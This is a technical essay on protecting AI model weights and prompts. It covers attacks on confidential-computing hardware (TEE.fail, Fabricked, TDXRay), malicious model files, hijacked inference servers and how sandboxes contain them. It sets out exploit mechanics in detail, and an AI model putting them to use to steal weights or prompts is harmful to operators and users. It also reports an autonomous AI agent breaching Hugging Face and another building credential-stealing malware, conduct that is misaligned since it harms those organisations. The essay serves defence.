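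With the Intel key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign any report, including reports for machines with no TDX protection. They took the key from a machine that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", the fully trusted status.

This also undermines trust in the GPU, although nobody had extracted an NVIDIA key. The GPU check depends on the processor's report. Once that report is false, the attacker's software can answer the check with evidence from a genuine GPU elsewhere, because nothing in the evidence shows that the GPU is attached to this machine. Chuang and colleagues did this with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running containers in TDX. They presented a GPU attestation from a different computer and ran a front end for a language model with no hardware protection.

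### The reply: physical attacks are out of scope

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel also kept its exclusion of such attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel had explained in a notice about two earlier attacks on DDR4 memory that its encryption gives only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and that it would not issue a CVE number.

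Intel offers a stronger mode that stores a check value with each block of memory. It helps against one of those earlier attacks, Battering RAM, which made two addresses lead to the same memory. It should not stop TEE.fail's interposer, which reads memory traffic without changing it. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update could change the encryption engine in current processors, and as of 2026 *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

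The remaining defence is to check which processor signed the report. Intel points out that a provider can identify the certificates of the machines it controls, so customers can judge how well those machines are guarded. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers go further and accept only listed processors in known, secure places. Such checks are being built by several blockchain networks, which were especially exposed because many let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, regardless of its location.

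Customers of large clouds need the check too. A stolen key works away from the processor it came from, so an attacker doesn't have to touch the customer's server. An intruder who controls a cloud host only through software could buy a server of the right generation, extract its key, and use that key to pass off an unprotected copy of the customer's virtual machine on the captured host as a confidential one. A confidential VM that was already running would stay encrypted, but at the next start, a key server that accepted any up-to-date Intel processor would release the model's key to the unprotected copy.

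### Fabricked: set-up writes that never arrive

Fabricked needs no physical access to the machine. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) assume an attacker who controls the host's hypervisor and its UEFI, the motherboard's start-up firmware. AMD treats both as untrusted, so the attack falls within its threat model.

An AMD server processor consists of several chips joined by an interconnect called Infinity Fabric. Routing rules in the interconnect send each request either to main memory or to a device such as a network card. The Platform Security Processor, a small processor that runs only AMD's firmware, sets the rules for main memory and locks them before the ordinary cores start. The UEFI sets the rules for devices and is then supposed to send the security processor a request to lock those too.

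The security processor's firmware never checked that the lock was on. That would have mattered little if device rules affected only devices, but the researchers found that the interconnect applied them first to the security processor's own requests, even those meant for main memory. (Requests from the ordinary cores to main memory ignored the device rules.)

The attack aims at the reverse map table, which records for every 4-kilobyte page of memory who may use it. The table lies in main memory, and some of its entries protect the table itself. It goes as follows:

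1. The attacker installs a UEFI that leaves out the call to lock the device rules, along with the call that reports the end of start-up.
2. Just before the host turns on SEV-SNP, its kernel adds a device rule that covers the table's addresses and leads nowhere.
3. The security processor writes the table's secure starting values, and the interconnect discards them.
4. SEV-SNP starts without an error. The attacker restores the old rule, and the table still holds whatever the attacker put there, including permission to keep changing it.

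The attacker can now overwrite the page where the security processor keeps a guest's settings and start-up hash. The page is encrypted, but apart from the reverse map table, nothing detects changes to it. One bit in the page turns on a debugging mode in which the host can have the security processor decrypt the guest's memory. The attacker waits until the guest has passed attestation, then overwrites the encrypted block that contains the bit. The new block decrypts to effectively random data, so the bit is on half the time, and the attacker repeats the overwrite until it is. Over 1,006 trials, this took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The guest can't detect the failed attempts.

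False attestation is even simpler. The attacker starts the company's correct virtual machine, copies its encrypted hash, starts an altered one and pastes the hash in. This worked every time. The genuine security processor signs the false report with its own key, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a signing key as in TEE.fail. In both attacks, the company's key server can't detect the attack by checking the signature. With Fabricked, the attacker can also wait for an unaltered guest to decrypt the model's weights and then read them from its memory.

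The researchers tested one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, on a motherboard that accepts custom firmware. They didn't test the attack on a commercial cloud, partly for fear of breaking a rented machine. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, which would stop an intruder but is a weaker obstacle to a cloud provider that orders its own motherboards. The researchers could not examine Intel's equivalent checks because they are undocumented, so the lack of results for TDX isn't evidence that TDX is safer.

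### AMD's fix, and how a customer can check it

Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published on 14 April, describes it as a missing check of the lock and rates its severity at 5.9 out of 10. That rating looks low because it assumes a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality, although the researchers read a guest's memory.

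By then AMD had released fixes for its main server processors, between 26 November and 15 December 2025. Its notice mentions "some Zen 5-based products" but also lists fixes for the older EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 series, which the researchers had been unable to test. One embedded processor still had no fix. AMD describes only the missing check, so the odd order of the routing rules may well remain in the hardware. The researchers say a verified lock is enough to stop the attack if the security processor then rebuilds its own map of memory.

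Customers can check for the fix themselves by comparing the firmware version in an attestation report with the minimum AMD lists (a value of 5 for the EPYC 9005 series). An unpatched machine can't simply report a newer version, because AMD processors derive the key that signs the report partly from their firmware version.

Even this check is doubtful on one older generation, the EPYC Milan processors in the 7003 series. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which these processors derive their signing keys. Someone who holds that secret can sign as any firmware version. A company with valuable weights has good reason to exclude Milan from its list of accepted processors.

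### TDXRay: prompts from the tokenizer's lookups

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) assumes an honest guest and an attacker who controls the host but has no physical access. The attack leaves the encryption and attestation intact, but the attacker learns which parts of memory the guest uses. For one step of running a language model, that is enough to reveal the user's text.

The step is tokenization, in which a program called a tokenizer cuts each prompt into short pieces of text and looks up a number for each, because a language model works on numbers. The lookup table sorts the pieces into many short lists. To find "Hello" in the researchers' example, the tokenizer goes to list 2,813, passes the entry for "PAINT" and stops at the entry for "Hello". Anyone who knows where the entries are and which ones the tokenizer touched can work out the word.

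The host has two ways to find out which memory a guest is using. The first relies on Intel's TDX Module, which lets the host temporarily block pages of a guest's memory, for instance to move the guest to another server. A guest that touches a blocked page stops, and the host's kernel receives the page's address. The attacker blocks all the tokenizer's pages except the one in use, and so gets a list of the pages in the order the guest uses them.

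A page holds dozens of entries, so the attacker also needs finer detail, which comes from the processor's cache. The cache keeps recently used memory in lines of 64 bytes. The host can address the same physical memory as the guest under a different encryption key. It gets no data that way, but TDX allows only one of the two versions of a line in the cache at a time, a rule that Intel describes as an improvement that keeps the cache consistent. If the guest's copy of a line is in the cache, the host's attempt to read that line collides with it. The host can detect the collision as a delay, or as the failure of a hardware transaction, a group of memory operations that the processor cancels when something interferes.

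The attacker must first find the table. For Meta's Llama 3.2, its 128,256 entries were spread over 2,175 pages. To find them, the researchers sent prompts that repeated a known word, then twice as many repetitions, then a different word, and looked for pages whose use doubled and then stopped. This took about six hours, but the result stays valid until the server program restarts. The attacker must also be able to send prompts to the model, which anyone can do on a public service.

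### How much of the prompt came back

The test ran llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, in a TDX guest on an Intel Xeon 6736P. The researchers took 500 one-sentence questions at random from a public dataset and observed each only once, with the table already located. A small language model then removed leftover fragments from the recovered text. They scored each result as

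1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text)

where the edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other.

| Model | Average similarity | Recovered perfectly, of 500 | Card number, expiry date and security code all recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 91.5% | 287 | 79.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 94.2% | 316 | 93.6% |

The last column comes from a separate test with 500 invented personal profiles. Tokenizing a question under observation took 62 milliseconds with Llama 3.2 and 346 with Gemma 3, delays a user would hardly notice.

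The models were small, about a billion parameters each, but that makes little difference because the attack depends on the vocabulary, not the weights. Companies that adapt a public model usually keep its vocabulary, so the attacker knows it even when the weights are secret. Running the model on a confidential GPU doesn't help either, because tokenization normally runs on the CPU.

The test conditions were also easier than a commercial service's because the guest had a single processor core and a dedicated program that received the prompts. A busy server tokenizes many users' text on several cores, which would make the traces harder to separate, and the researchers did not test vLLM or SGLang. I would expect a lower score on such a server, but an attack that recovers nine tenths of a prompt could do much worse and still be serious.

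Hornetz and colleagues released their code, so others can run that test.

### Who can close the side channel

Intel's threat model for TDX excludes side channels of this kind and leaves them to software developers. In November 2025 the researchers notified Intel and companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private AI, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. AMD's notice *TDXRay*, dated 12 May 2026, describes the techniques as known behaviour that is also outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. The researchers tested only Intel processors, but earlier work had demonstrated cache attacks on AMD's confidential VMs.

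AMD's advice is practical for the tokenizer. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the ordinary table with a data-oblivious one, in which every lookup produces the same kind of access pattern whatever the word. Lookups became 52 to 369 times slower, but each still took only microseconds, far less than the model needs to answer a short prompt. The company can make this change itself without waiting for Intel or its provider. The change protects only the tokenizer, so any other program in the guest whose memory accesses depend on private text needs a similar fix.

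Intel would have to make the more general fixes. TDX has no setting that lets a guest refuse page blocking, even if the guest never moves between servers. Letting the cache hold both versions of a line would remove the collisions, but would require changing the processor. Until then, a monitor inside the guest could look for the unusual number of page faults that the attack causes.

### A curious operator and a determined one

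| | TEE.fail | Fabricked | TDXRay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | An interposer on a genuine server, and control of its kernel | Control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware | Control of the host's kernel, and a way to send prompts |
| Demonstrated on | Intel Xeon, 5th generation; AMD Zen 5 | AMD Zen 5 | Intel Xeon, three generations; prompts on one |
| What the attacker gets | Signing keys, and with Intel's the power to forge attestation | Guest memory and false attestation | Text of prompts |
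| Within the vendor's threat model | No | Yes | No |
| State of fixes | None for current processors; customers can check whose processor signed | AMD firmware, since late 2025 | None in hardware; developers can change the tokenizer |

Confidential VMs still stop a curious employee or an intruder who merely copies a virtual machine's memory. But an intruder with root on the host can load TDXRay, which runs as a kernel module, and put users' prompts at risk within hours. The weights are safer because the other attacks are harder to carry out. Fabricked requires new firmware and a restart, which ends every virtual machine on the server, and it fails against a company that insists on patched versions. Forging an attestation requires a stolen key and a customer who doesn't check whose processor signed it.

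A determined operator owns the building, the motherboards and the kernel, and has time. Encryption makes an attack by that operator more work and more likely to be discovered, but doesn't guarantee protection. Intel and AMD publicly excluded physical attacks from their threat models years ago, and their replies are consistent with that, but the operator is the party best placed to carry out such attacks.

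TEE.fail requires both physical access to a server and administrative control of its host kernel. A large cloud operator employs thousands of people, and few of them have both. A provider can make the attack much harder for any one employee, but not for the company acting as a whole, by separating the two jobs and proving to customers which processors are in its data centers.

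## A malicious model file opened at each level

The TEE.fail and Fabricked attacks require control of the host, but an attacker who publishes a malicious model file starts with no access to the machine and waits for someone to load the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites monitoring that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months. A conversion worker, a program that downloads public models and rewrites them in a format the company's inference servers accept, must routinely open files from strangers.

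### How opening a file runs code

Pickle stores a Python object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, which a small interpreter inside Python runs. As *PickleBall* (2025) explains, one instruction imports a Python function by name and another calls it with arguments from the file. A legitimate model file uses them to call functions such as one that turns stored bytes into a tensor, an array of numbers such as a layer's weights. An attacker's file uses them to call a function that runs a shell command. The format is designed to call functions, so the attack doesn't need a bug, and people have published warnings about it since 2011.

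PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, relies on pickle but offers a restricted loading mode, weights_only, which rebuilds only tensors and simple values and refuses to import anything else. Researchers have broken this mode at least twice, although PyTorch's documentation described it as safe.

The first flaw, CVE-2025-32434, came from a second format, TorchScript, which saves a model as a small program that PyTorch's own engine runs. *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (Zhou and Song, 2025) reports that the loading function still accepted TorchScript files in restricted mode, and that weaknesses in the engine let the pair run commands of their choice. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixed it.

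Zhou also found the second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which was in the restricted interpreter itself. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the interpreter applied an instruction meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object, and it did not check that a tensor's declared size matched the data in the file. A crafted file could therefore corrupt memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 fixes the flaw. Restricted loading is still a large improvement over ordinary pickle, which an attacker can exploit without a bug in the loader.

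Some models openly include their own code, because a new design may use calculations that the standard libraries lack. The developers publish this code as Python files next to the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. These include well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs the files only if the user sets the trust_remote_code option, and they then have the same permissions as any other program the user starts.

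Leaving the option off has not always stopped malicious code from running. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, a library for image and video models. The library fetched a repository in two steps and checked for permission only in the first, so code that arrived only in the second ran unchecked. Version 0.38.0 fixed this. In Transformers, an attacker could put the payload in a model's configuration file. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* reports that on versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, the payload ran even with the option off if a companion package named kernels was installed.

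Even when a format holds only data, an attacker can exploit bugs in the programs that read it. One such format is GGUF, which llama.cpp reads with C and C++ code. To reserve memory for a tensor, llama.cpp multiplies the tensor's dimensions, which come from the file. If the product is too large for the integer type that stores it, it wraps round to a small number. In an example from GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), a tensor that needs exabytes gets 4 megabytes. The program later writes past the end of that block, which may let the attacker run code. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* describes another overflow, which bypassed the fix for a similar 2025 bug and wrote at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of the reserved memory.

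*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) offers some evidence the other way. It reports fuzzing a GGUF parser for 24 hours, over 12 million runs, without finding a memory error. The paper does not conclude that the parser is secure, and one day of fuzzing is weak evidence of safety when the format's main parser needed two fixes for memory errors in a single year.

### What the worker holds

A worker usually has to open a pickle file to convert it to a safe format. In early 2024, *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, by the security company HiddenLayer, described a crafted model that ran code inside Hugging Face's conversion service as soon as the service loaded it.

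The service used an access token to propose changes to any repository on the site, and the program kept that token in an environment variable. The code could also reach the network, and it contacted an outside server. HiddenLayer then built a similar application and replaced one of its functions from inside. The replacement was still there for the next user, so an attacker could probably have altered every model converted afterwards. HiddenLayer did not take the token. The token's account had made 42,657 contributions, and users tended to accept them because they came from Hugging Face.

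The malicious code did all this without an escape, using only the worker's own files, network connection and credentials. On a rented cloud server, it can get credentials even if none are in the worker's files, because providers run a service at an internal address that issues temporary ones to programs on the machine.

An attacker who controls a worker can also use it to reach other systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion in which a malicious dataset ran code on a processing worker. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, gained control of the server running the worker, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. According to the security company Elastic, the worker was a Kubernetes pod, which by default consists of ordinary containers.

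### The same file at four levels

Suppose a worker with the usual network access and credentials opens the malicious file, and the operator has changed only the isolation around the worker.

| Level | What the code can take at once | What it needs for an escape | What stays out of reach without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The worker's files, network access and credentials | A flaw in the host's kernel or the container runtime | The host and other containers |
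| gVisor | The same | A flaw in the Sentry, then one in the Gofer or in host code the Sentry can still call | The host and other sandboxes |
| MicroVM | The same | A flaw in KVM, in the VMM's devices, or in host code that handles the guest's packets and disk | The host and other guests |
| Confidential VM | The same, and any keys released to the machine | The same as for a microVM, usually with a larger VMM | The host and other guests |

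The second column hardly changes from row to row, so the loss inside the worker depends on what the operator put there.

In a container, the malicious file's code can immediately try a published exploit for the host's kernel, such as the one for Copy Fail. Under gVisor the same exploit most likely fails, and in a microVM it compromises at most the guest's kernel.

A confidential VM's encryption does not help here, because the hostile code runs inside the guest, and attestation can make the attack worse. If the company's key server releases model keys to any machine that started with the approved software, hostile code that becomes root in the guest can request a new attestation report, which will still contain the correct start-up hash. The code could then collect keys for models the worker had not yet opened.

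Some companies use a confidential VM for another reason, such as converting secret weights on a rented server. gVisor's default platform needs no virtualization hardware, so they can run a gVisor sandbox inside the VM and keep the keys outside the sandbox.

### A worker with no network, no credentials and no GPU

Conversion mostly copies numbers from one layout to another, and scanning searches a file for known patterns, so neither normally needs a GPU. The operator can therefore run these jobs in gVisor without forwarding any commands to NVIDIA's driver, or in Firecracker, which can't attach a GPU. Some ways of compressing weights run the model on sample text and benefit from a GPU, but that job can start from the converted file.

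Conversion does not need the network either, provided the operator splits the work:

1. A small program with network access downloads the repository and stores the bytes without interpreting them.
2. A new sandbox opens the files, read-only, and writes the result to an empty directory or disk. It has no network device and no credentials, and the host limits its memory and running time.
3. The host destroys the sandbox. A third program, which holds the upload token, checks the format of the result and publishes it.

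This arrangement would have stopped HiddenLayer's attack at several points. The token would have been in another program, the code could not have contacted an outside server, and any change to the converter would have been deleted with the sandbox. HiddenLayer similarly advises against running even sandboxed code from strangers in the same application as an important service. In a microVM, leaving out the network card also blocks the route PwnEscape used, because the guest then cannot send packets to the host's networking code.

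A list of permitted websites protects a worker much less than cutting off its network access. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November the security company JFrog found fake models that stole credentials and sent them out through Hugging Face itself. Limiting a worker to Hugging Face would not have stopped the credentials from leaving. The AI agent that made the malware tested it on its own machine and accidentally published that machine's API key and database password. JFrog found no sign of other victims.

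The converted file can still carry data out of the sandbox. *Bleeding Llama* describes a flaw in Ollama, a program for running models locally, in which a GGUF file declared a tensor larger than the data it supplied. During conversion, Ollama filled the rest of the new tensor with whatever was in its memory. That could include users' text if the server also answers users, but a sandbox that opens one model and then disappears holds little worth stealing. Hostile code can also write any weights into the converted file, but the attacker already chose the original weights, so this adds little unless the sandbox handles several people's models.

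A scanner cannot replace the sandbox, and it belongs in the same kind of sandbox because it also has to parse the hostile file. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their own working exploits to Hugging Face, with permission and several weeks after the flaws became public. Two of them, in a format called Skops, were labelled "Safe" because none of the site's scanners supported that format. One scanner relied on the file extension to recognise a malicious pickle, so it reported the same bytes as "not a pickle" under another extension. Harmless Keras models with a certain kind of layer were labelled "Unsafe". A scanner is useful for discarding known malware with little work before conversion.

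### Do safe formats make isolation unnecessary?

Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle files, which can run code when loaded. A safetensors file starts with a header in JSON, a plain text format for structured data, that gives the name, type, shape and position of each tensor. The rest of the file is raw numbers, and nothing in it is an instruction. According to *CryptoTensors* (2025), many leading models now come in safetensors by default. A company that accepts only safetensors, and runs only model code it has reviewed, has removed the easiest attack, so it has much less reason to put a microVM around each load.

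A safetensors file still has to be parsed, though the parser is small. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) notes that malformed or overlapping tensor positions can cause a denial of service, and recommends checking them at load time. A crash does much less harm than a stolen token. GGUF's overflows show that data-only formats can also allow memory corruption, but those were bugs in a C and C++ program, and the main safetensors library is written in memory-safe Rust.

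The other files in the repository leave a bigger gap. The Transformers and Diffusers flaws ran code from configuration and pipeline files, so safe weights would not have prevented them. Digregorio and colleagues make the same point about PyTorch's restricted mode, which only shifts trust to whoever supplies the code that defines the model's architecture.

A plain JSON file can run code if the loader turns its contents into function calls. Keras, a library for building neural networks, describes a model's layers in JSON. Digregorio's team wrote a description that named Python's function for starting other programs as a layer, and Keras called that function while loading the model. Keras's developers limited which functions a file could name, but the team got around the limit by using Keras's own internal functions to turn off safe_mode, a protective setting. Google's security team told the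 researchers that "models are code" and that it would not treat safe_mode as a security boundary. Users do treat it as one, and of 53 practitioners the researchers surveyed, 44 worried about hostile code when the setting was off and 8 when it was on.

Few companies can accept only safetensors files, because older models, and many that small groups publish, exist only as pickle files. The conversion worker has to open these and convert them before anyone can load them safely, so a company that uses safetensors everywhere else has all the more reason to isolate that worker.

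## A hijacked inference server at each level

A company that converts every model in an isolated worker still has to load the result on an inference server, which continuously accepts input from strangers. The server usually needs a network, credentials and a GPU, all of which the conversion worker can do without, plus the weights. An intruder who takes over the server therefore has more to steal and can attack more of the host.

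### What the server has to hold

A GPU can compute only on decrypted weights, so the server needs them decrypted even if the company encrypts the model file on disk. The server normally also has users' prompts and the model's answers in plain text, because it tokenizes the prompts and turns the model's output back into text.

While producing an answer, the server stores intermediate results for every token (short piece of text) so far, because the model reuses them for each new token. This store, the KV cache, is mostly in GPU memory. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts its size at 400 kilobytes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens takes up 400 megabytes.

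Many servers also have credentials, such as a token for the storage service that holds the model files. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026), the Ollama flaw that leaked one process's memory into converted models could expose API keys, the operator's instructions to the model and other users' conversations. Engineers often connect Ollama to coding agents, and then the output of the agents' tools passes through the server too.

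Shi and colleagues count 146,000 lines of code and 31 published flaws in vLLM. With the libraries it depends on, the code totals 3.6 million lines.

### How outsiders got in

NVIDIA's Triton is an inference server that runs models from any major framework. Two of its components exchange data through a region of shared memory whose long random name is meant to be secret. In August 2025, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* reported that one of Triton's error messages revealed this name to whoever had sent the request. Triton also let clients name a region of shared memory for their inputs and outputs, to avoid copying large amounts of data, but did not check that the region belonged to the client. An outsider without a password could therefore read and change Triton's private memory and use that access to take over the server. According to Wiz, the attacker could then obtain the model weights and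 users' data, control the model's answers and move further into the company's network. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07.

An error message was also the first step in exploiting a vLLM flaw that NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* dates to February 2026. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses so that attackers don't know where it is. vLLM's reply to an invalid image contained one of these addresses, which cut the guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* traces the second fault to a video decoder that vLLM used through the OpenCV library. The decoder could write one colour channel's data into a smaller block of memory meant for another, so an attacker could take over the server by sending it a link to a crafted video.

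vLLM has no authentication by default. According to GitHub's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026), setting an API key did not help, because an attacker could use a route that processed the video before checking the key. Only servers running a video model were vulnerable, as GitLab notes, and version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

NEAR AI, which runs models in confidential VMs, reported that in November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of its inference servers (NEAR AI, 2026). On 8 November the attacker could have seen requests in progress on that server, including those sent in confidential mode. From there the attacker reached an internal system and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that ran outside the confidential environment.

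Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, puts more of the blame on NEAR AI's set-up. SGLang has an administrative function for updating a model's weights, which can run code contained in the data it receives. Operators are meant to protect it with a password, but NEAR AI never set one. A bug in NEAR AI's proxy, which forwards outside requests, then let the attacker's request through. On this account, a password would probably have stopped the attack. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) adds that NEAR AI has not named the affected SGLang versions, leaving other operators unsure whether they are exposed.

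### From the server to the host

At all four levels, the intruder gets whatever is inside the environment, as the code in a malicious model file does. Here that means the weights, prompts and credentials. Triton can serve many models at once, so one takeover can expose them all. The levels differ in how hard it is for the intruder to reach the host and other customers' models.

In a container, an intruder with one working exploit for the host's kernel or NVIDIA's driver can get every model on the machine. gVisor blocks most kernel exploits outside the driver, but it helps less here than with a conversion worker because the inference server needs the GPU, and gVisor has to pass the server's driver commands to the host.

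A virtual machine that runs an inference server needs GPU passthrough, which Firecracker doesn't support, so it needs a different VMM. Passthrough confines a flaw in NVIDIA's driver to the guest. Unlike a conversion worker, an inference server needs a network card, so an attacker can still reach the host's networking code. Exploits such as PwnEscape also need control over the guest's packets, which a hijacked program normally lacks. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes a separate Triton flaw that, combined with others, lets an outsider run code as root. If Triton runs directly in the guest rather than in a container there, such an intruder may be able to take control of the guest's kernel without another bug.

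A confidential VM does not make the escape harder, but an intruder who reaches the host still can't simply read the neighbours' confidential VMs.

### Why attestation does not detect the takeover

A customer who requested a fresh attestation from NEAR AI's server during the attack would most likely have received a valid one, because the processor does not recalculate the start-up hash when an intruder changes a running program.

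Shi and colleagues used an older vLLM flaw to replace one function in a running server, the one that looks up which parts of the KV cache belong to a request. Their version always returned the first request's cache. When two simulated users sent "Hello, I am Alice" and "Hello, I am Bob" at the same time, both received a reply that greeted Alice. The GPU ran only legitimate programs, but with the wrong inputs. GPU attestation covers firmware and settings, so it would not have detected the change.

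Attestation is better at exposing a server that has its protection turned off. Miller reports that an attacker breached Phala, another private inference provider, through a server running in a developer bypass mode. Miller argues that the hardware would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Customers can also use attestation to refuse servers running inference software with a known flaw, provided the evidence covers that software.

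It also lets outsiders identify the code to inspect. NEAR AI publishes its code, and teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, had reviewed dozens of its software images since July. According to Miller, teemoon noted in August that SGLang's administrative functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. But teemoon missed the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a more successful review. Before WhatsApp launched the feature, the auditors found several flaws that broke its privacy protections, and Meta fixed them.

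### Separating the parser from the weights

vLLM's video-decoding code doesn't need access to the model weights. An operator could run it as a separate program in a gVisor sandbox, without a GPU or credentials, and pass only the decoded frames to the server. An attacker who exploited February's flaw would then have gained access to little beyond the videos in that sandbox.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes early work on a more thorough split. Most of the inference server, including the parts that change often, runs as untrusted code. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights and prompts, passes them to the GPU or other AI chip, and encrypts the answers before returning them. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, and the signature shows that several engineers have reviewed the code. A hijacked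 inference server would therefore handle only encrypted data. Signatures alone may not stop an attack like the one with Alice and Bob, though, because that attack used legitimate programs.

Shi and colleagues designed GIFT to stop a hijacked inference server from mixing one user's data into another's answer. The user's device converts the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key, so vLLM schedules requests that it can't read. A monitor of 5,600 lines, in its own virtual machine, has sole control of the GPU and records which user owns each part of GPU memory. The researchers worked out in advance which inputs affect which outputs in each GPU program. When vLLM submits a program, the monitor uses this information to block it if any output would mix two users' data, as when Alice's cache is used to calculate Bob's answer. In tests without confidential hardware, GIFT cut the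 number of requests a server could handle by at most 5%.

GIFT assumes that the serving software never needs to read the content of users' data. That mostly holds for text, but a server can't decode a video without reading it. The decoder would have to move to the user's device or into the monitor's virtual machine, where a flaw like February's would do the most damage.

| What the intruder controls | Weights | Users' text |
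|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference server | Readable | Readable |
| Anthropic's design: untrusted part of the inference server | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Anthropic's design: the server that receives and tokenizes prompts | Not present | Readable |
| GIFT: vLLM | Not covered by the guarantee | Encrypted |
| Either design: the trusted loader or monitor | Readable | Readable |

### One model or tenant per sandbox

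Giving each model or customer its own server and sandbox limits a takeover to that model or customer. The sandbox sometimes has to cover several machines, because large models run on many GPUs and the machines exchange messages.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that several inference servers, including vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, unpacked network messages with pickle without checking who sent them. Developers had copied the code from one project to another. An intruder on one machine could use a flaw like this to take over the others serving the same model, so the network between those machines should be closed to everything else.

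### Credentials and outgoing traffic

Intruders look for credentials because they are easy to copy and work from anywhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*, Wiz counted security incidents at nine or more AI developer platforms in October 2026, where attackers searched for stored environment variables. In two cases they used stolen keys to call Amazon's AI service Bedrock, about 800,000 times in 30 hours with one key and 1.7 million times in 13 hours with the other. Keys that expired after an hour would have cut both attacks short, unless the attackers could still fetch replacements.

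IMDA, a Singapore government agency, recommends replacing tokens after every use and dividing internal clusters so that credentials stolen from one machine give access to little else. Vercel's firewall runs on the host and can add credentials to outgoing requests, which keeps them out of the sandbox. An intruder can still send requests through the firewall but can't steal the credentials for later use.

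Users also put credentials in their prompts, and the operator can't set an expiry date on those. The security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords and keys between July and November 2026, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Prompts leaked from at least three providers. Thieves took a couple of hundred of the fake Amazon keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests.

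Some containment failures in 2026 went through a network path that the operator had left open, not through the VM boundary, as Vercel pointed out when it announced its challenge. An inference server mostly answers incoming connections, so an operator can block nearly all outgoing ones. That would have stopped the published version of the Ollama leak, in which the attacker made Ollama upload the leaked memory to an outside server. But a server that accepts links to videos has to fetch them, which is another reason to give that job to a separate program.

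Anthropic also suggests limiting the outgoing bandwidth of servers that hold decrypted weights. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes, and copying it at one megabyte per second would take about 39 hours, which gives the operator time to notice. The limit doesn't protect prompts, since a long conversation is only a few kilobytes of text. An intruder can also send users' text out in the model's answers, which a firewall has to let through, just as Bob's reply included Alice's name.

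### A server with one model and one tenant

Isolation can look pointless when a physical server runs one model for one customer. An intruder who hijacks the inference server already has the weights and prompts, and there are no neighbours to attack, so escaping to the host would seem to gain nothing. The NEAR AI case partly supports this view. The company describes no escape from the virtual machine, yet the attacker reached other systems from the inference server. A stronger VM boundary would not have protected the requests on that server.

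But the host may enforce the limits on the server. Vercel puts its firewall on the host so that code inside the sandbox can't change it. An intruder who becomes root on the host can switch the firewall off and copy the weights at full speed. The host may also have credentials that the inference server lacks, like the cloud and cluster ones that the intruder at Hugging Face collected in July. Malicious code on the host can also survive a restart of the inference server, or stay there until the provider rents the machine to someone else.

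An ordinary container can be enough on a dedicated server if separate network equipment enforces the traffic limits and the host has no credentials that work elsewhere. The second condition is hard to meet under Kubernetes, because every machine in a cluster needs a credential for the cluster.

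## What each level costs, and when the cost is justified

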